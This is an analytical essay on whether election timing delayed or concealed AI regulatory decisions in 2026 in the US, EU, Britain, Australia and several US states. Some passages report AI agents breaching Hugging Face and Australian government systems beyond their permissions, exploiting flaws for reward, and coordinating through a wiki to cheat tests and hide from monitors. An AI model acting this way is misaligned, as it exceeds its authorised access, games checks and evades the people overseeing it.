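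Lawmakers can keep numerical thresholds current by updating them on a schedule. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year, but the legislature still has to adopt them and could delay an inconvenient update until after an election. Lawmakers can also base triggers on events. A limit on computing power may be out of date in two years, but "the model entered another company's computers without permission" will probably still describe a serious incident.

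False alarms are a harder problem. Suppose officials test 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The test catches 9 of those but also flags 5 per cent of the safe ones, about 50 models. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged models are dangerous, so an automatic ban would mostly block safe models. Companies would lobby against the rule, and legislators might well repeal it.

The right response depends on how bad each mistake would be. Leverty and Grace assumed that missing a failing insurer is about 40 times as bad as examining a sound one. On that ratio, an examination is worthwhile once the chance of failure passes about 2.4 per cent. If the same ratio held for AI, a 15 per cent chance of danger would easily justify a second test. Suspending a safe model is much worse than testing it again. If it were half as bad as missing a dangerous model, suspension would be worthwhile only when the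 chance of danger was above 33 per cent.

This favours graduated triggers like those in insurance. A first warning could automatically start an independent test, and suspension could become compulsory only after much stronger evidence. Between those two points, officials could keep their discretion but have to publish their reasons within a week if they decided not to act, so that any bad decision made before an election would be public. They could leave out details that would help an attacker and give them to an independent reviewer instead.

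## US decisions on AI before and after the November 2026 midterms

US federal officials had few fixed thresholds or deadlines for AI in 2026, so they could largely choose when to act on a dangerous model and what to publish about it. Insurance and banking regulators with similar freedom delayed acting before elections. Americans voted for the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate on 3 November, so the year offers a first test of whether officials also delay AI decisions before elections.

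The predictions about delay and credit claiming matched events poorly, and those about hiding matched somewhat better. The administration restricted two powerful models less than five months before the vote. It also passed up a chance to be seen testing models, which would have been popular, and the best evidence suggests this was because of lobbying by technology executives and worry about China. Officials withheld a good deal of information, but they began long before the vote and were still doing so just after it. A warning about internet encryption came 29 days after polling day, and outsiders can't yet tell whether officials held it back because of the election.

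### What voters wanted and what the theories predicted

In May, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters. Kahn reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) that 79 per cent wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it had a stake in the result, but CSIS also described the wider public as overwhelmingly in favour of federal regulation, even if it slowed innovation.

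Such polls measure how many people favour a policy, but not how many would change their vote over it. Suppose 80 per cent of voters favour testing and 20 per cent oppose it, but only 1 in 100 supporters would switch parties over the issue, compared with 1 in 10 opponents. A government that introduced testing would gain 0.8 percentage points of the vote and lose 2. These invented figures show how a president could ignore a lopsided poll for electoral reasons.

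President Trump was not on the ballot, and the constitution bars him from running again. In their study of the pandemic, Pulejo and Querubín found an electoral effect only where the leader could seek another term, so any effect on Trump's own decisions might be weak. But his party could lose its majorities in Congress, and with them control over congressional investigations. In September, the Democratic congressman Pat Ryan promised hearings on OpenAI's conduct if his party won the House, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

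The older research implies that if the administration wanted credit, it would have introduced model testing before the vote and advertised it. If it wanted to avoid blame, it would have left responsibility with the companies, delayed restrictions that users would notice, and kept quiet about failures. An incident already in the news would have brought quick and visible action. Nobody registered these predictions before the events, so hindsight may have shaped them.

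| Date in 2026 | Days to the vote | Event | Stated reason | Prediction | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | 182 | CAISI announces testing agreements, then deletes the announcement | Conflict with a planned executive order | Advertise testing | Contradicts |
| 21 May | 166 | Trump postpones the order on testing | Risk to the US lead over China | Sign it publicly | Contradicts |
| 2 June | 154 | Trump signs a narrower order without a ceremony | Security without heavy regulation | Sign it publicly | Does not decide |
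| 9 June | 147 | News breaks that officials have told CAISI to pause public evaluations | Work on carrying out the order | Hide | Does not decide |
| 12 June | 144 | Export controls take two Anthropic models off the market | Ways around the models' safeguards | Delay | Contradicts |
| 21 July | 105 | OpenAI says its agents breached Hugging Face; the White House is "monitoring" | None | Quick, visible action | Contradicts |
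| 4 August | 91 | The White House keeps its testing framework private | None | Hide | Does not decide |
| 14 September | 50 | Trump dismisses guardrails for AI | US lead over China | Move towards public opinion | Contradicts |
| 25 September | 39 | OpenAI says its agents accessed government websites | Company's review of its models | None for the government | Does not decide |
| 29 September | 35 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord; Trump orders a new name for AI | Cooperation instead of regulation | Visible action, with responsibility left to companies | Supports |
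| 12 October | 22 | News breaks of a plan to move testing officials to the White House | Poor coordination | Keep testers at a distance | Does not decide |
| 8 November | 5 after | AP reports that the centre's staff answer informally to the White House | None | Keep testers at a distance | Does not decide |
| 3 December | 30 after | The accord's first deadlines | None | Checks come after the vote | Does not decide |
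| 2 and 5 December | 29 and 32 after | The government warns about encryption; two companies explain why | Speed up the switch to safer standards | Hold bad news until after the vote | Does not decide |

### The order that Trump postponed

The push for testing began with Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April, not with the electoral calendar. The announcement alarmed the intelligence agencies, and NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* reported that the administration became noticeably more receptive to AI safety over the following weeks. Officials drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May.

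Trump called it off that day, while some of the executives were travelling to Washington. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China. Kahn described a burst of lobbying just beforehand. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, phoned the president, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

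Nobody in these accounts mentions the midterms, and Sacks's worry about a later administration concerns a time well after them. Ideology probably mattered too, since Trump had repealed President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, more than 21 months before the vote.

The lobbying explanation partly overlaps with the electoral one. CSIS noted that political groups were putting millions of dollars into the midterms, and a president might give way to wealthy executives because his party needs their money. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had written to him that same week asking for compulsory testing, so he would disappoint part of his coalition whatever he did. If he was thinking about the election, he put donors or investors ahead of the voters polled.

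Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks had secured a shorter testing period of 30 days, and he and another White House adviser had pushed for wording that ruled out compulsory licensing. CSIS compared the order with a leaked draft and found the two otherwise largely similar. The postponement lasted 12 days, so it looks very different from the delays in insurance and banking. An official who feared that testing would affect the election would have waited until after November.

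The way the order was signed also fits poorly with credit claiming. The White House had planned a ceremony in May but held none in June. As O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), the White House instead stressed on social media how little it was doing: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". That message makes much more sense if it was aimed at the technology industry than at the 79 per cent of Republicans who wanted testing.

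### Silence at the testing centre

CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach and reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre deleted the announcement a few days later. Sources quoted by Gold in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from late August, said the White House had asked for the deletion on the grounds that the announcement would conflict with the coming executive order. This suggests that the administration was not seeking credit for the agreements.

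In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated this from a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June, which relied on unnamed sources. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the testing process, so the stated reason for the pause should have ceased to apply around the beginning of August. That month, Congress began asking why the centre was not publishing. The centre was still not publishing its research on 8 November, according to an Associated Press (AP) report carried by ABC News.

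This fits the definition of hiding, because the centre had released such reports before and officials gave no public reason for continuing the silence. But it is poor evidence of an electoral motive, because the pause began about five months before the vote and was still in place five days after it, though that is too soon to show whether publication would resume.

A struggle between agencies explains some details better. Gold reported that officials had also kept the centre out of meetings with other agencies, which would help a rival agency take over the work but wouldn't keep bad news from voters. Some officials wanted the NSA to run the testing. The centre also lost two directors in a few months, one within days of being hired, and that disruption alone could have slowed its publications.

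Its budget was about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. That fits a broader pattern in which governments tend to neglect prevention regardless of election dates.

The testing framework also stayed private. On 4 August, three days after the deadline set by the order, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft went to Washington to review a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’* that the White House had no plans to publish it, but could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside criticism or something else. Officials nearly met the deadline, but nothing obliged them to publish the framework.

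This case is a weak test of an electoral theory, which can explain either publishing the framework or withholding it. Publishing strict rules would have pleased most voters, while publishing weak ones might have embarrassed the government. Nobody outside the government can tell which prediction applies without seeing the framework. The order had already made the technical standard secret in June, for a plausible security reason, but officials could still have published a summary.

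In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, would move to the White House and report to two of the president's advisers. A White House official cited coordination problems. The AP's account of staff answering informally to the White House came out five days after the vote, but The Information had revealed the plan 22 days before it, so the AP's timing doesn't show that anyone held the news back.

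The move also goes against the prediction that politicians delegate to avoid blame, because it brought the testers closer to the president. But it could give the White House more control over what the testers publish, as critics quoted by the AP feared. Others told the AP that it might bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's future publications will be better evidence of the motive than the move itself.

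### Restrictions on models in June and July

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order ruling out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw both. Officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, while Anthropic said the government was overreacting and had no technical basis for its decision. The government let the models return after working with Anthropic on their security.

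Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". Officials cleared a full launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traced these events and argued that the scheme was voluntary only in name. The think tank is close to the Democrats, but its dates come largely from public statements and news reports.

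These restrictions are the clearest counterexamples to the idea that governments delay action before elections. They imposed immediate costs on two large American companies and their customers less than five months before the midterms, when the minister in the earlier worked example would have waited. National security is the most natural explanation, since officials feared that people could misuse the models for cyberattacks.

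Another possible explanation is hostility towards Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to remove limits on military use of its models. But officials also restricted OpenAI's model without any such dispute, though they treated OpenAI more gently.

The government may have intervened more often than the public knew. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" after NSA reviews, and that its reasons for keeping this secret were unclear. Voters would probably have approved, so blame avoidance explains the secrecy better than credit claiming does. If people knew that the NSA had cleared a model, they could hold the administration responsible for what the model did later. Secrecy could also protect the agency's methods, or spare the president an argument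 with supporters who dislike regulation. VandeHei gave no dates for the reviews, so nobody can yet compare them with the electoral calendar.

The Center for American Progress argued that secret rules would create a different electoral danger, because an administration could give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other side. This was a hypothetical case, and the Center had no evidence that it had happened.

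### OpenAI's agents and the official response

If visible incidents produce quick government action, the Hugging Face breach in July should have done so. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI research model ran their own code on 41 servers inside Hugging Face's systems and copied four private collections of code. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's network.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. Around the end of May, a team at the company noticed that agents were leaving one another messages in a software tool and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring system raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. OpenAI published these findings in August, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws to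 finish a task.

Members of Congress proposed the audit and kill-switch bills within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. This speed is consistent with credit claiming, since proposing a bill takes little effort and attracts attention. Gold reported in late August that Congress still had not passed a general AI law. The White House told Reuters that the president's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, but it took no comparable public step until the accord, ten weeks after the disclosure. State attorneys general moved sooner, and Alabama's had sent OpenAI a subpoena by the time the company published its findings.

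The breach injured nobody, which may explain why the president felt little pressure. Older research on quick responses mostly concerns storms, corporate collapses and epidemics, where many voters suffer losses or fear them. Fixing AI tests would also have imposed costs on an industry that the administration wanted to protect.

OpenAI did not disclose a further incident, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it in September. For about two months, its agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

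After the Hugging Face breach, Ryan and another congressman had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. Nolan also reported that OpenAI set the terms for the outside experts who reviewed the breach. They could examine only about a week of events and spent a few days at the company's offices.

All of this is concealment by a company, so it doesn't show whether politicians hide failures from voters. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to stay silent. It was launching a new model, Astra, that its researchers had warned was harder to monitor, and it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. The government would share responsibility only if officials had known about the wiki and kept quiet, and no evidence has emerged that US officials did.

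The same distinction applies to OpenAI's announcement of 25 September that its agents had used the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reported that the agents had read public information from both agencies. OpenAI found no sign that they had entered accounts or changed anything. The news came out 39 days before the vote, an inconvenient time for the party in power. It would bear on the government's conduct only if the agencies had noticed the activity earlier, and it is not known whether they did.

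### From a "SICK conspiracy" to an accord

On 14 September, seven weeks before the midterms, Trump said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. According to WPLG's *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026), he played down any need for new limits and said he didn't want to give up the country's edge over China. He had given almost the same reason in May. If Trump had been following the polls, his position should have softened as the midterms approached, particularly after the summer's incidents.

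Fifteen days later, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". It asks for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as press ahead, sound optimistic and let the companies police themselves. Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only a start.

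The accord fits the theories better than any of the year's other decisions. Trump acted in front of cameras five weeks before the vote, after the incidents had become news. The accord placed no burden on voters. It also made the companies responsible, so if another agent escaped, the president could say its developer had broken a promise.

Even so, the midterms may have made no difference. The vice-president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and the June order had taken the same voluntary approach. President Biden's administration had also obtained voluntary safety promises from leading AI companies in July 2023, more than 15 months before a federal election. Presidents of both parties have therefore found such agreements attractive whether or not an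 election was near.

It is also hard to say whether the government rushed. A page of promises needs less checking than a regulation. The AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The first deadlines under the accord fell on 3 December, a month after the vote, so voters had seen the signing ceremony but could not yet judge its results. But companies need time to arrange audits, and a deadline about two months after signing is not suspiciously late.

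On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The change attracted attention and required almost nothing of the government, which is typical of credit claiming, but Trump used it to claim credit for the technology rather than for making it safer.

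In July the White House said that it was monitoring an incident, which treats the problem as real. In Hood and colleagues' terms, Trump's remarks on 14 September were a counter-attack, denying the problem, and the accord then made others responsible. The last two steps alone would fit a staged retreat, but the earlier acknowledgement does not, so the administration's retreat was no more orderly than the ministers' retreats over exam results.

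### The encryption warning after the vote

On 2 December, the NSA urged the operators of sensitive US networks to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that the companies would not publish their methods and would change their own systems by mid-2027. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

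A government that wanted to keep frightening news from voters would have waited until after 3 November, so a great deal depends on when officials first knew. The published accounts give two dates for two different things:

- **Rapid progress:** Since the summer, at least three AI companies had been telling the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption, according to VandeHei. The administration asked them to pause this work, and both sides kept the talks secret for months.
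- **A specific weakness:** Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic curve cryptography, a widely used method of protecting data, in October, and OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. This comes from unnamed sources in a New York Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026).

Officials therefore knew before the vote that a problem might be coming, and they may have known about the flaw itself. The companies say they reported their findings promptly, but they have declined to give exact dates (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found*, 2026). A prompt report would have reached the government about a month before the vote if Anthropic found the flaw in early October, but it might have arrived after the vote if the company found the flaw on 30 October.

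There were good reasons to keep the details secret. Replacing encryption takes years, and an attacker could use the details in the meantime. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the research. But these reasons don't fully explain the timing of the warning. It revealed no method, so the NSA could have issued much the same advice in October.

Officials may have been waiting for confirmation, because a false alarm about the encryption used by banks could do great damage. OpenAI's result in November gave them a second finding to rely on. VandeHei reported that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, which makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that officials deliberately held it back.

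The warning also looked badly prepared. On 2 December, the NSA issued one notice alone that described a significant threat and another with two other bodies that said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which even security experts struggled to judge the danger and Bitcoin's price plunged. If officials had spent a month waiting for a convenient date, they would probably have used the time to agree on their message.

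That market reaction shows why a government might have wanted to avoid such a warning in October. But a motive is not evidence that anyone acted on it, and the date alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose officials learned of the flaw on 1 October and were equally likely to warn the public on any day from then until the end of the year. Of those 92 days, 58 fell after the vote, so the warning would have had a 63 per cent chance of coming after it. Even if a theory made a post-election warning certain, the date would raise that theory's odds relative to random timing by a factor of only about 1.6.

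The companies said they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", so messages about that decision must exist. They could settle whether the election affected the timing. If an official wrote in October that the warning should wait until after polling day, that would be strong evidence of hiding. The electoral explanation would be much less plausible if the drafts showed that the NSA was waiting for OpenAI's confirmation.

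### What one election can show

The cases in the table are not independent, so counting the judgements would overstate the evidence from the year. For instance, Trump's decision in May and his remarks in September both reflect his view that regulation would help China, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

The cases that contradict the predictions don't rule out an electoral effect either. Insurance regulators intervened less often before elections, but they still intervened sometimes. The midterms could likewise have kept US officials from restricting several other AI models, even though officials imposed export controls in June. To estimate an effect, researchers would need to know how many models gave officials reason to act and how often officials did nothing. That count is impossible for now because the NSA's reviews are secret.

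There is also no good year to compare with 2026. AI models were much less capable in 2025, and companies disclosed few incidents like the Hugging Face breach. The comparison with 2027 won't be clean either, because the Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a campaign group for AI safety, predicted in August that major AI legislation would pass within eight months. If a law passes in the spring, legislators may have postponed the decision until after the election, or the new majority may simply want the law.

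One year is still enough to disprove the claims that a US administration will always leave powerful models alone before an election or always follow the polls on AI. In a few cases there is also direct evidence about motives, and for the May postponement it points to industry lobbying and competition with China.

No official has yet said that anyone was told to delay or hide an AI decision because of the midterms. This should lower confidence in the electoral explanation, but only slightly so soon after the vote, because detailed testimony about the rules delayed in 2012 did not come out until 2013. Starting in January, the Democrats' new committee chairs will be able to demand documents, but they will have their own electoral reasons to publish some and not others.

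## AI rules under other electoral calendars

A government three years from an election has little electoral reason to put off a rule. If such governments postpone AI rules as readily as those about to face voters, the electoral calendar is unlikely to be the main cause of the delays. The European Union, Britain and Australia were all about 18 months or more from a general election when they made major decisions on AI in 2026, while several US states were much closer to one.

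### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, and the European Parliament agreed in June 2026. National governments gave final approval at the end of that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Most duties now start in December 2027.

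The next European election is in June 2029, about 43 months after the Commission proposed the delay and 36 months after Parliament agreed to it. The main practical reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the aim as supporting companies as they comply. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the US government was also attacking EU technology rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had only bought itself time.

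The new dates are hard to explain as blame avoidance. Legislators moved the start of the duties from 34 months before the 2029 election to 18 months before it. For AI built into products such as machinery and toys, the duties now start in August 2028, ten months before the vote. Legislators worried about the election would have moved the start past it, or kept it as early as possible so that voters had time to forget.

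The same law also banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people. A popular, visible measure went ahead while a preventive one was delayed, as in California in September 2024. California was weeks from an election but the EU was three years from one, so this pattern is weak evidence of an electoral motive.

EU laws also need the support of national governments, and at least one of them is usually close to an election. In June 2025, for example, Sweden's prime minister, who faced voters in September 2026, called for a pause in the EU's AI rules. But no government could have postponed the duties alone.

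### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The party won the election that July and repeated the commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws. The next general election must be held by August 2029.

More than two years later there is no bill, and the explanations for the delay have kept changing. In early 2025, unnamed Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. By June the government was reportedly planning a more comprehensive bill instead (Simmons & Simmons, *AI View*, 2025). Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords in November that she could not confirm the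 timing.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted. Scotland, Wales and many English councils had voted six days earlier. If ministers had been holding the bill back until after those elections, the speech was the natural time to announce it.

In a Lords debate on 4 June, a peer asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd, why the government had changed its approach. She answered that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. Another peer cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, in which 89 per cent of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers (Hansard (2026)).

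Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer, but the government came no closer to introducing the bill. In September a parliamentary committee on human rights called for comprehensive legislation. Shortly afterwards, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quoted a lawyer who thought this overstated the position, because a developer who copies material without permission mainly risks being sued by the copyright owners.

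On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain hopes to conclude it at the G20 summit in November 2027. When asked about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable for a bill (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

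Burnham's evidence explains fairly clearly why he spoke when he did. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript that the committee member Liam Byrne published, Burnham cites a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, conversations with the heads of AI companies, and a sharp rise in reported cyberattacks that used AI. None of these relates to an election that may be 32 months away. But they explain his warning better than they explain why there is no bill. A country can legislate at home while it negotiates abroad, and Burnham accepted that safeguards might be needed before the summit.

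The bill fits the definition of delay unusually well because we can measure it against the government's own promise. Blame avoidance before an election does not explain the delay, which began almost as soon as the government took office. Credit claiming might explain it, because if voters forget, a government has reason to save a popular law for the end of its term. This explanation would be more plausible if ministers introduced the bill in 2028, and less plausible if they went into the election without introducing one.

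Waiting also leaves the AI Security Institute vulnerable to a change of government at the next election. The institute is a unit within a government department, and no law requires it to exist. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned in the June debate that a future government could close it overnight.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 19 June 2026, while researching medical spending. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and the agent took both public and non-public files. No patient's records were among them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from almost 100 pages of official emails and messages:

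- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email almost 36 hours later.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms the flaw.
- **19 September:** By about this date, nine days after the email, the prime minister's office has been told.
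- **24 September, Australian time:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach in New York.

The messages also show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. That is news management, but the next federal election was not due until about May 2028. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the government's own inquiry, found that officials had good procedures for malicious attacks but none designed for this kind of incident, which is a simpler explanation for the slow start. It also found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method.

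Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, called the late notice unacceptable and the impact "relatively minor" on the same day (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)). In Hood and colleagues' terms, he combined a qualified denial with blaming someone else. Both statements were largely true, so they are weak evidence that he was trying to avoid blame.

On 10 November, about 18 months before the election, the government promised an AI safety regulator with power to impose heavy penalties. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but at first withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The full text later became public.

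Australia was already preparing AI laws to start in 2027 (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)) before it learned of the breach. A member of the House of Lords mentioned its planned mandatory standards on 16 July, about two months before OpenAI told anyone in Canberra about the breach (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The same government had dropped an earlier plan for mandatory rules in December 2025, so it changed direction twice when no election was near.

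Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, told Reuters that ministers seemed to have decided local politics favoured action even if the United States objected. Politicians can respond to public opinion at any point in a term, so this political motive does not depend on the electoral cycle.

A case from New South Wales offers limited evidence on whether governments hide AI incidents before elections. After Albanese's announcement, the state's premier, Chris Minns, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a state crime research database, even though he faced an election six months later, in March 2027. But OpenAI already knew about the incident, so he may have expected the news to come out.

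### Colorado, California and New York

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 to prevent discrimination by systems used in hiring, lending and similar decisions. The law was due to take effect in February 2026. In May 2025, Governor Jared Polis and other leading Democrats, including two candidates for governor, asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027. Technology companies also wanted changes. Talks over who should be liable for harm failed, and in August 2025, 14 months before the November 2026 election, legislators delayed the law until 30 June 2026.

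The requested delay to January 2027 would have put the law's burden after the vote, as an electoral theory predicts. The legislature instead chose a start date closer to the election, moving it from nine months before the vote to four. In May 2026, legislators replaced the law with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. That fits the theory better, though they had to act before their session ended that month or let the old law take effect.

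California offers the neatest comparison because the same governor acted on two AI bills on the same day of the year. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic AI harm, on 29 September 2024, 37 days before a general election. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, 13 months before the next one. At first sight, he blocked a preventive law when an election was near and accepted one when it was far off.

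That reading has two problems. First, California also held a special election on 4 November 2025, on a plan to redraw its congressional districts. Newsom led the campaign for the plan and signed SB 53 only 36 days before the vote. Second, the two bills were very different. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down, whereas SB 53 relies mainly on publication and reporting. Between the two bills, experts Newsom had appointed recommended greater transparency. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

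New York fits the electoral prediction best. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, less than 11 months before her re-election vote, on condition that legislators amend it. The original bill would have taken effect 90 days after she signed it, in March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, two months after the election. The amendments also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

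Hochul could therefore claim credit for a safety law before the election, while companies would not feel its effects until afterwards. But she said she wanted to match California's SB 53, and the new text does follow it closely. AI companies and investors had lobbied against the original bill. Eight days before she signed, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave any governor a reason to prefer a milder law.

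### The cases side by side

The table lists decisions by how close they were to a general election, closest first. For Britain it uses the latest possible election date, since the prime minister can call an election sooner.

| Decision | Months to the vote | Stated reason | Who pressed for it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California vetoes SB 1047, September 2024 | 1 | Bill judged models by size, not use | AI companies and investors | Blocked |
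| Colorado replaces its AI law, May 2026 | 6 | Make the rules workable | Businesses and the governor | Weakened and delayed |
| New York amends the RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10 | Match California | AI companies and investors | Passed, but weakened and delayed |
| California signs SB 53, September 2025 | 13 | Protect the public without harming the industry | Safety groups and Anthropic | Passed |
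| Colorado postpones its AI law, August 2025 | 14 | More time to revise it | Businesses and the governor | Delayed |
| Australia promises a regulator, November 2026 | 18 | Prevent another breach | AI researchers | Promised, not yet passed |
| Britain puts international principles first, November 2026 | Up to 32 | Common principles should precede national law | AI company heads wanted guardrails; nobody is known to have asked for a delay | Delayed |
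| EU postpones high-risk duties, June 2026 | 36 | Late standards; help for companies | European businesses | Delayed |
| Britain leaves out an AI bill, May 2026 | Up to 39 | Existing regulators know their sectors | US government, by some earlier accounts | Delayed |

All three decisions made in the last 12 months before a vote blocked, weakened or delayed a rule, as did four of the six made further from a vote. If those seven setbacks were distributed at random among the nine decisions, all three pre-election decisions would be setbacks 42 per cent of the time. New York's decision also passed a law, and if it is counted that way instead, the share of setbacks is two-thirds in both groups.

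Delay is therefore common at every distance from an election, and these cases give no good reason to think it is more common close to one. Elections may still contribute to delay alongside other causes. The January 2027 start dates in New York and Colorado are the best hint that they do.

The other causes are easier to see. The EU's duties would have been hard to apply in any year because technical standards were missing. Industry lobbied for a softer or later law in Brussels, Denver, Sacramento and Albany. Pressure from the US government grew in 2025 and reached nearly every government in the table at once, so it could cause delays unrelated to their electoral calendars. US pressure does not explain every case, since Australia promised a regulator even though Washington objected to its other technology laws.

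### Why famous cases mislead

Adding ten more well-known cases would not solve the problem, because people are more likely to notice a postponement that looks suspicious. Suppose legislators consider 100 AI bills shortly before elections and 100 at other times, and postpone 20 in each group. Journalists report half of the postponements near an election but only a tenth of the others. Anyone who collects cases from the news will find ten postponements before elections and two at other times, even though elections had no effect on postponements.

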